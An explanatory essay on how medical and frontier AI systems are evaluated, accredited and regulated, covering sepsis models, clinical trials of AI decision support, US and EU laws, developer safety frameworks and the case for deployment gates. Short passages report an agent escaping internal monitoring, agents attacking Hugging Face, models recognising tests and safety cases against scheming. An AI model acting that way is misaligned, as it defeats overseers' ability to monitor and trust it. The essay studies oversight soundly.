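The problems with Epic's sepsis model were in its definition of sepsis and its choice of inputs, not its arithmetic. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues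 (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The model did better than the original at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

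To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four sites had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Even with the right threshold for each site, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged didn't have sepsis.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

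The study wasn't designed to show whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health organisations still had the original. Randomised trials of sepsis alarms are feasible, since MetroHealth, one of the four systems, published one in 2022. In that trial, an earlier alarm also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alarm group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Because the trial tested the alarm and the pharmacist together, it doesn't show what an alarm would achieve by itself.

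### How the FDA sets the evidence required

The eye test reached clinics after a demanding trial, but the sepsis model reached them without one. Regulators need a way to decide beforehand how much evidence each use requires. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a method for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. It issued the document as a draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version.

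The draft has seven steps:

1. State the question that the AI model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

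The risk in step 3 depends on the model's *influence*, which is how much the decision rests on its output rather than other evidence, and on the *consequence* of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If the company relies on the model alone, both influence and consequence are high, and it needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. In another example, a model is used to check how full each vial of a drug is. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but staff separately measure a sample from each batch, which reduces the model's influence.

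If the evidence is too weak, the company can gather more of it, rely less on it by using other evidence, add safeguards, or change the model. It can also narrow or abandon the use.

The framework doesn't cover telephone triage, but the health line can apply the same reasoning. A wrong decision could kill a caller in any version of the service. The assistant has limited influence if a nurse listens to the call and makes up her own mind, but if she reads its summary and agrees 99 times in 100, it has nearly as much influence as it would without her. The health line should measure that influence by counting how often nurses overrule the assistant, and how often they do so when it is wrong, rather than judging it from the job description.

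The draft sets no numerical thresholds and encourages companies to discuss their plans with the agency early, so two companies with similar models could end up with different requirements. Aviation's tables make requirements more predictable, but they depend on a list of functions, and drug companies use AI in so many ways that such a list would soon be incomplete.

### Generative AI before the regulators

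A therapy chatbot is harder to assess because a conversation can move outside the intended context of use within a few sentences. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed such devices in November 2025, when the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

Agency staff asked the committee, whose advice isn't binding, to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults diagnosed with depression, then versions available without a prescription or for younger users. Without a prescription, no doctor has confirmed that the user has depression rather than, for example, early psychosis. Evidence for the prescription version therefore wouldn't cover the others.

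In one of the best trials then available, researchers at Dartmouth randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder to a generative chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised use. People on a waiting list also know they are getting no treatment, which can make a treatment look better than it is.

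In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and promise of generative AI in patient care, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the proposal as "competency-based". The term recalls medical training, in which supervisors assess trainee doctors skill by skill. Exams are a reasonable surrogate measure for doctors partly because everyone who passes has also spent years treating patients under supervision. A language model can pass without that experience, so competency tests would still need to be checked against patient outcomes.

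The route to approval for the most ambitious systems is still unsettled. In June 2026, ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, chose teams for a three-year effort to build an AI agent that would provide specialist heart care around the clock. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, reports that the programme aims to make the FDA define a lasting path to authorisation. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, found that turnover among senior officials had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Frequent model updates would strain even a system that lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance.

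Many tools never reach this stage. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, as long as they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. An assistant that advises callers directly wouldn't qualify.

### Language models in real clinics

Some of the strongest evidence on language models in everyday care comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks for mistakes. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore, and red for a safety concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

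*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits, some with an AI decision-support tool and some without. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. GPT-4.1's reviews showed reductions of 19% and 22%, so relying on them instead would have made the tool look better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

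Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate changed direction and favoured the AI group, with 23% lower odds of failure. Adjustment mattered because the researchers had randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the groups were unbalanced at some clinics, including one with 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. The adjusted result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial didn't show a benefit, though a modest one remained possible.

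Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. These ratings are a surrogate for patient outcomes, and they improved without a detectable change in the outcome itself. The benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect, since failures were rarer than expected and Penda's care was already good. Alternatively, the tool may have improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave.

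The design of a study in Nigeria could help separate these explanations. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics draft a care plan and then revise it, if they wished, after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians examined the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. A physician who has seen the patient can often tell whether a health worker overlooked a symptom, which a reviewer can't tell from the notes alone.

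In the Kenyan trial, experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. A better way of getting clinicians to act on good advice might therefore help patients more than a more accurate model would.

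Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe, but they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients. Even if they would have recognised every case, the zero-failure bound rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,600. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency care, the callers of most concern to the health line.

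A short trial can miss rare benefits too. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), a Nairobi clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. A missed defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. But a single story can't show how often the tool helps clinicians make a diagnosis or distracts them from one.

The researchers estimated that a trial able to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients. A trial of the health line's assistant would need to be similarly large. If nurses miss 1 emergency in 1,000 and the assistant would halve that rate, a randomised trial would need about 47,000 emergency calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 50 emergency calls a day, that would take more than five years.

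A qualified surrogate could shorten the trial. Stroke patients recover better if they get clot-dissolving treatment sooner, so the health line could compare the time from call to treatment for callers with strokes. That time is a much closer measure of patient benefit than a benchmark score, though it wouldn't cover emergencies in which the assistant causes other harm.

### Devices with little clinical evidence

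Most medical AI has had far less testing than IDx-DR or AI Consult. In 2021, Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 126 of 130 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been tested only retrospectively, on data that hospitals had already collected. In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices. Makers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which often doesn't require a clinical trial.

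Defenders of this system reply that evidence should be proportionate to risk. Software that measures the size of a heart on a scan does a job that radiologists already do and can check. Testing it on stored scans with known answers may be enough, and a randomised trial would delay a useful tool while adding little evidence. A company may also have given the FDA evidence that it never published. If a trial with more than 9,000 patients couldn't settle whether AI Consult helps, regulators can't reasonably demand a larger one for every device.

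This is a good argument for devices with little influence or minor consequences, and for those like IDx-DR where other research connects an accurate result to a benefit. But it assumes that the accuracy figures are sound. Stored data can make a system look more accurate than it is in use, as the fall from 97% to 87% in the eye clinics shows, and equivalence to an older device means little if nobody tested the older one properly. The size of an outcome trial also doesn't justify skipping a local accuracy study. The Michigan researchers used records their hospital already had, and any hospital could have run a similar check in the background before it let the alarm interrupt a nurse.

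Requiring evidence in proportion to risk does little to reduce the testing the triage assistant needs. A missed emergency can kill, the assistant's influence grows as nurses come to trust it, and no earlier research shows that accurate AI advice gets callers to hospital. The health line would therefore need at least a modest trial comparing callers who speak to the assistant while a nurse listens with callers who speak only to a nurse.

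## Who decides that a method is ready

Suppose the health line runs that trial, and an outside firm reports that the assistant passed. The report is useful only if the method is sound, the firm applied it competently, and the result is good enough for the assistant to take calls. In established fields, different bodies usually make these three judgements.

### Three approvals

For lead in drinking water, for example, a standards body or regulator approves a measurement method after laboratories have tried it on samples of known lead content. An accreditation body checks that a particular laboratory can carry out the method. A regulator sets the legal limit and decides what happens when a water supply exceeds it.

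Laboratory accreditation follows ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard last revised in 2017. Assessors examine a laboratory's staff, equipment, records and impartiality, and how it calculates the uncertainty of its results. Laboratories also compare their results on identical samples. Accreditation covers a list of specific tests, so a laboratory accredited only to test for lead can't claim to be accredited to test for bacteria.

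A laboratory that uses a published standard method must show that it can perform the method properly. If the laboratory invented the method, it must also produce evidence that the method suits its purpose. AI evaluation has few agreed standard methods, so a laboratory that evaluates AI would usually have to produce this evidence, and its assessors would have little to compare it with.

| Approval | Lead in water | AI at the end of 2026 |
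|---|---|---|
| Of the method | Standards bodies and regulators publish tested methods | No body approves evaluation methods across the field |
| Of the evaluator | Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 | California and Connecticut are setting up schemes |
| Of the system | Regulators apply a legal limit | Regulators decide for some products, such as medical devices, and developers or buyers for most others |

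Buyers should also check what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, sets requirements for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. That certification doesn't show that a company's products work, since a company with exemplary procedures can still sell an assistant that misses strokes.

### A competent evaluator with an unproven method

An evaluator could give the assistant all 500 textbook cases, score the answers without error and still learn little about phone calls. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want proof of the method to be a separate requirement. They cite US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on computer models of reactor accidents, which calls for comparing the models' predictions with experimental data. That comparison is necessary even when the analyst is skilled at running the program.

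For AI, they would have research bodies run validation studies and share the test materials. Evaluators would justify their choice of method for each question, and an oversight body would decide whether the justification was good enough. For now, that body could check only things like expertise and quality control. It would require validated methods as they became available and approve evaluators for particular kinds of work.

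In the meantime, evaluators would have to disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. They could also report "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. In a report to the health line, they might write that the assistant recognises strokes in scripted calls, but that nobody has a validated way to predict whether frightened callers will follow its advice.

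The weakness of phasing in duties is that it sets no deadline for anyone. A firm that sells a quick benchmark has little reason to pay for a study that might discredit it. If companies choose their own evaluator, a firm that admits it can't answer a question may also lose the work to one that offers a score. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving part of a compulsory industry fund for developing methods, and barring companies from choosing who evaluates them. The disclosure rule probably needs both measures to work.

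### What US laws require

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a scheme for designating independent verification organisations. It is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, but the law doesn't require them to prove that these are valid. The agency could add that requirement. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed one of the scheme's standards would be relevant but not conclusive.

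The other main measures apply to "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The table relies on Kalkar and colleagues for Illinois and the federal bill, and on *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, for New York.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Must methods be valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | In effect January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | None for developers; designated evaluators report yearly on their methods | Not stated; the agency could require it |
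| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | No such rule reported; auditors must be "competent" |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect January 1, 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No; it requires disclosure only |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026, not law | Assessments every six months by licensed evaluators | Not yet; a federal centre would develop evaluation frameworks and standards |

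The federal bill comes closest to covering all the approvals, because it would license evaluators and address their methods. Illinois requires an audit but names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. That could leave the developer to judge its own auditor's competence.

Disclosure laws do get developers to publish their methods. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's earlier transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Outsiders can criticise a published method, but publication doesn't show that the method works.

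None of this would do much for the health line, because the Illinois law and the federal bill cover catastrophic risks, which don't include a missed heart attack. Connecticut's pilot scheme, enacted in May 2026, is closer to what the health line needs, because up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems in use against state standards.

### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act does cover systems like the triage assistant, because its list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients. Developers of such systems must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply.

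The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to make the start depend on when standards and other support were ready. The duties would start by December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as triage, and by August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to drop the link to standards and use those two dates as fixed start dates.

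Immature methods therefore delayed the rule but not the deployment. Under the agreed dates, a European health line could launch its assistant in late 2026 without first meeting the Act's accuracy requirement, though other laws, such as medical device rules, might still apply. Aviation's draft standard for machine learning instead keeps learned components out of the more critical functions until better methods exist.

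The delay is defensible because without a standard, a company can't know how much evidence is enough, and authorities in two countries might judge the same file differently. The dates are also fixed, so nobody can prolong the delay by finishing the standards late. But legislators could have kept a smaller duty in the meantime, such as requiring developers to publish how they measured accuracy and what they couldn't measure.

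### Developers' own gates

For most frontier models, the developer decides when to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal safety group recommends what to do, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

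A gate like this fails if testers underestimate the model because of weak elicitation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had overhauled its controls the month before. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, use by staff and public release. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

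Alignment tests have stopped at least one release. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in these tests. OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is good evidence that it will act on a bad result, but the decision doesn't show how many faults the tests miss. Outsiders also can't tell from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November whether the newer model behaves better or recognises the tests more often.

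Other companies have similar rules of varying strictness. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a review of the safety case before the public release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to hold back a model until the required safeguards were in place. A February 2026 revision softened that commitment and put more weight on published risk reports.

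Under all these policies, the company largely chooses the tests, judges whether its own staff ran them well and decides whether the model passed.

### How to build a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context of use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, then gives evidence for each and explains why that evidence is enough. Reviewers look for ways the argument could fail, and the developer answers their objections, gathers more evidence or narrows the claim.

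The health line's main claim might be that, with a nurse checking, the service tells fewer than 1 in 10,000 adult emergency callers to stay at home. That could rest on these claims:

- The assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, as 3,000 error-free calls suggest.
- The nurse catches at least nine in ten of its misses, as she did with 29 planted errors.
- The test calls resemble real ones, and the doctors who judged them noticed the mistakes.
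- Staff will repeat the tests if the model or the callers change.

A reviewer might object that half of the assistant's real misses are subtler than the planted errors. If the nurse catches only half of the subtler misses and nine in ten of the rest, she lets through 30% of all misses (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and the service fails 3 callers in 10,000. The main claim could therefore be false even if both test results are accurate.

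Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims for a different danger, that a model secretly works against its developer. The claims are that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors can detect any reasoning about it. If monitors can't detect that reasoning, the second and third claims are much weaker, because the developer could mistake an undetected attempt for no attempt.

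In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

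Even in an old industry like aviation, a safety case is unreliable unless capable people try to find fault with it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser failed to check their work properly.

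### Who pays

Developers usually choose and pay the outsiders who check their work. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many top-rated securities backed by risky mortgages collapsed with the housing market.

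Shopping around for an evaluator can produce a false pass even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a system has a serious fault, and each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of missing it. A developer who commissions three evaluations and publishes only the best has a 66% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.7³).

SB 813 lets evaluators take market-rate fees from the company they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, also rules out payment that depends on findings, and adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier companies. These rules remove the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again next year still has one.

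Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would assign the evaluators. Drug companies already pay fees towards the FDA's reviews without choosing the reviewers. The fund is the better remedy, but it needs legislation, and somebody has to keep its administrator independent too.

Help in kind creates a similar dependence. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Without the credits, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do a smaller investigation. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and the two might share blind spots.

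### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for them in more detail. Someone who tests a model from outside can't see how the company monitors its own AI agents or what those agents have permission to do. Embedded evaluators get that access under tighter security, so the developer has less reason to refuse it.

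METR reported in October that two researchers with deep access for three weeks found several ways for an agent to escape OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found that reinforcement learning runs weren't monitored when the exercise began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Assessors get the resources that they and OpenAI agree each evaluation needs, whereas an employee might stumble on a problem nobody had thought to include.

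Under the terms for publication, Apollo Research will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. It may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Readers will therefore know that evidence is missing, but they won't be able to judge it. Kalkar and colleagues would also send the full report to an oversight body, so that somebody outside the company could judge the evidence.

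Critics also doubt that access is enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix what evaluators find. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators will answer the developers' questions, because developers set the terms. They add that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps with the companies' own staff and contractors, and cite a warning that the two groups often share ideas about which risks matter.

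These criticisms don't rule out embedding evaluators now. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. But an evaluator inside OpenAI cannot tell the health line whether its callers will get an ambulance.

The health line can hire its own evaluator, agree beforehand that the results will be published, and ask which of its questions no validated method can answer. It can't make the developer hand over training records or earlier test failures. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to require developers to share such information, under security rules, with evaluators of systems in use.

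## Whether immature evaluation should block deployment

Suppose the health line's evaluator reports that the assistant did well, but that no validated method can predict how frightened callers will respond to its advice. The managers can wait for a better method or launch on the evidence they have. Regulators face the same choice on a larger scale, and they have made different decisions. The FAA keeps learned components out of critical functions for now, while the EU postponed its rules and let deployment continue.

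### The case for a gate

Buyers often can't judge a product's risks themselves. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's most capable AI to the liniment that Clark Stanley sold Americans as snake oil. In 1916, a government laboratory found that the liniment was mainly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine. His customers could notice whether their joints still hurt, but someone who calls an AI system for advice during a heart attack may call only once, and can't tell whether the advice is good until it is too late.

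Some harms are also irreversible. A court can award damages to the family of a caller who stayed at home and died, but it can't undo the death. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

A further argument is that developers improve their evaluation methods only when approval depends on it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug companies produce evidence because they can't sell a drug without it, whereas rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that a company tests more when the regulator has a veto, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would. The company also wants the regulator's trust, because it will need approval for its next product.

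A promise to test after deployment is weaker than a requirement to test before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 post-approval studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Some of the studies may have needed longer, but a regulator has less leverage over a product that is already on sale.

Other supporters include Markus Anderljung and colleagues. The AI Now Institute quotes them as calling a government licence for widely deployed frontier models a more preventative approach. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt some development if nobody could justify the assumptions behind the tests.

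### The case against

Delaying a good product may harm the people who need it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 post, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. According to the post, the FDA took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina, and experts estimate that delays to this family of drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they get the blame when an approved drug harms someone but rarely when a patient dies waiting.

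Propranolol is a favourable example because it worked. Other drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths, and a longer wait for those would have saved lives.

The post also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months many AI models last. But research and trials take up much of a drug's time, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the main burden of a gate is the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Some AI tests are much quicker, such as a hospital checking Epic's sepsis model on its own stored records. Still, even a one-year wait would use up most of the life of many models.

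Some evidence can be gathered only after a product is in use, as with the rare side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. Similarly, no one can fully learn how real callers respond to the health line until they call. Requiring such evidence before launch would block deployment permanently.

The existing service may be untested too. If the health line has never checked what happened to callers its nurses told to stay at home, blocking the assistant leaves callers with a service whose failure rate is also unknown. This is a good reason to test the nurses and the assistant in the same way. The two still may not be equally risky, because different nurses make different mistakes, while a fault in the assistant can recur on every similar call.

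A gate can also favour large companies. The post argues that they can afford lawyers and delays, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. Carpenter and Ezell partly support this. They suspect that approval regimes work best when a few firms dominate an industry, because a regulator can watch a few firms more easily. Shared test materials would reduce the cost for small developers, but someone would have to pay for the materials.

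### Driverless cars that are 10% safer

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many more people would die if driverless cars were held back until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

Kalra and Groves compared releasing driverless cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In one example, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these faster, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Across the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined, early release saved more lives in the long term in all of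 them, and in the near term in most.

Most of the gain from early release comes from improvements made afterward. A car that is 10% safer prevents a ninth as many deaths per mile as one that is 90% safer. If the early cars had never improved, they would have saved fewer lives by 2070 than the nearly perfect ones released 20 years later. The argument for early release is therefore much weaker for a triage assistant whose developer never finds out what happened to the callers.

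Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars really are 10% safer than human drivers. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell. By the formula in Kalra and Paddock's earlier study, showing a 10% improvement from deaths alone would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than 2,300 years for a fleet of a hundred cars. A rule that allowed cars on the road once they were 10% safer would in practice admit cars that somebody believed to be 10% safer, and some might be worse than human drivers.

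The study makes a strong case against demanding near-perfection. Immature evaluation raises the separate question of how sure regulators should be that a car meets their standard. Kalra thought the right policy probably lay between the two scenarios, because a bad crash could turn the public against all driverless cars. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

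### How sure is sure enough

A simple model shows how the required confidence depends on the stakes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system is good. Compared with carrying on as before, a good system yields 1 unit of benefit a year, and a bad one does *L* units of harm. If a good triage assistant would save five lives a year by shortening the queue, and a bad one would cause 20 additional deaths, *L* is 4.

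If *p* is the probability that the system is good, deploying it is worth p − (1 − p)L a year on average. This is positive when

p > L / (1 + L).

Suppose the health line has a weak test, which catches half of bad systems and has a false alarm rate of 10%. After a pass, the probability that the system is good is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.878.

A better test, which catches 90% of bad systems with the same false alarm rate, would raise the probability to 0.973. The table shows the average yearly value of deploying the system untested and of deploying it only if it passes one of the tests.

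| Cost of a bad system (*L*) | Probability needed | Untested | Weak test | Better test | Waiting a year for the better test pays if use would last more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | nearly 9 years |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2 years |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.18 | 0.54 | 1 year |

When *L* is 1, the health line needs neither test, because the 80% it started with is enough. When *L* is 9, passing the weak test isn't enough, so the health line should wait.

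When *L* is 4, the weak test justifies deployment, but the better test doubles the yearly value. If the health line expects to stop using the system *T* years from now, launching today is worth 0.32T and waiting a year is worth 0.64(T − 1), so waiting is worth more if *T* is greater than 2. A model that the developer will replace in 18 months should go into use now or not at all, while a service that will run for ten years can wait.

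Better tests also allow more systems into use. Deployment is worthwhile when *L* is below 7.2 (0.72/0.1) with the weak test and below 36 (0.72/0.02) with the better one. A company that wants to sell AI for dangerous jobs therefore has its own reason to pay for better methods, if buyers or regulators refuse to rely on weak ones.

With an immature method, the health line may not know how good its test is. Suppose it thinks the test is equally likely to catch 90% of bad systems or only 10%, and *L* is 6. If it deploys on a pass without finding out which, the average value is 0.12 a year. If it first measures the detection rate with planted faults, it can deploy on a pass when the test is good, which is worth 0.60 a year, and reject the system when the test is useless. The average is then 0.30. So it can be worth delaying a launch to study the test, even if nobody improves it.

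### Thresholds that vary with the disease

Researchers usually design drug trials so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit would do patients the least harm overall, counting the harm from both approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They found that 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%. It is somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, for which the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

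An earlier version of the study, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows where the difference comes from. It measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using national data on death and disability. Taking an ineffective drug scores 0.07, because of side effects, while going without an effective one scores 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

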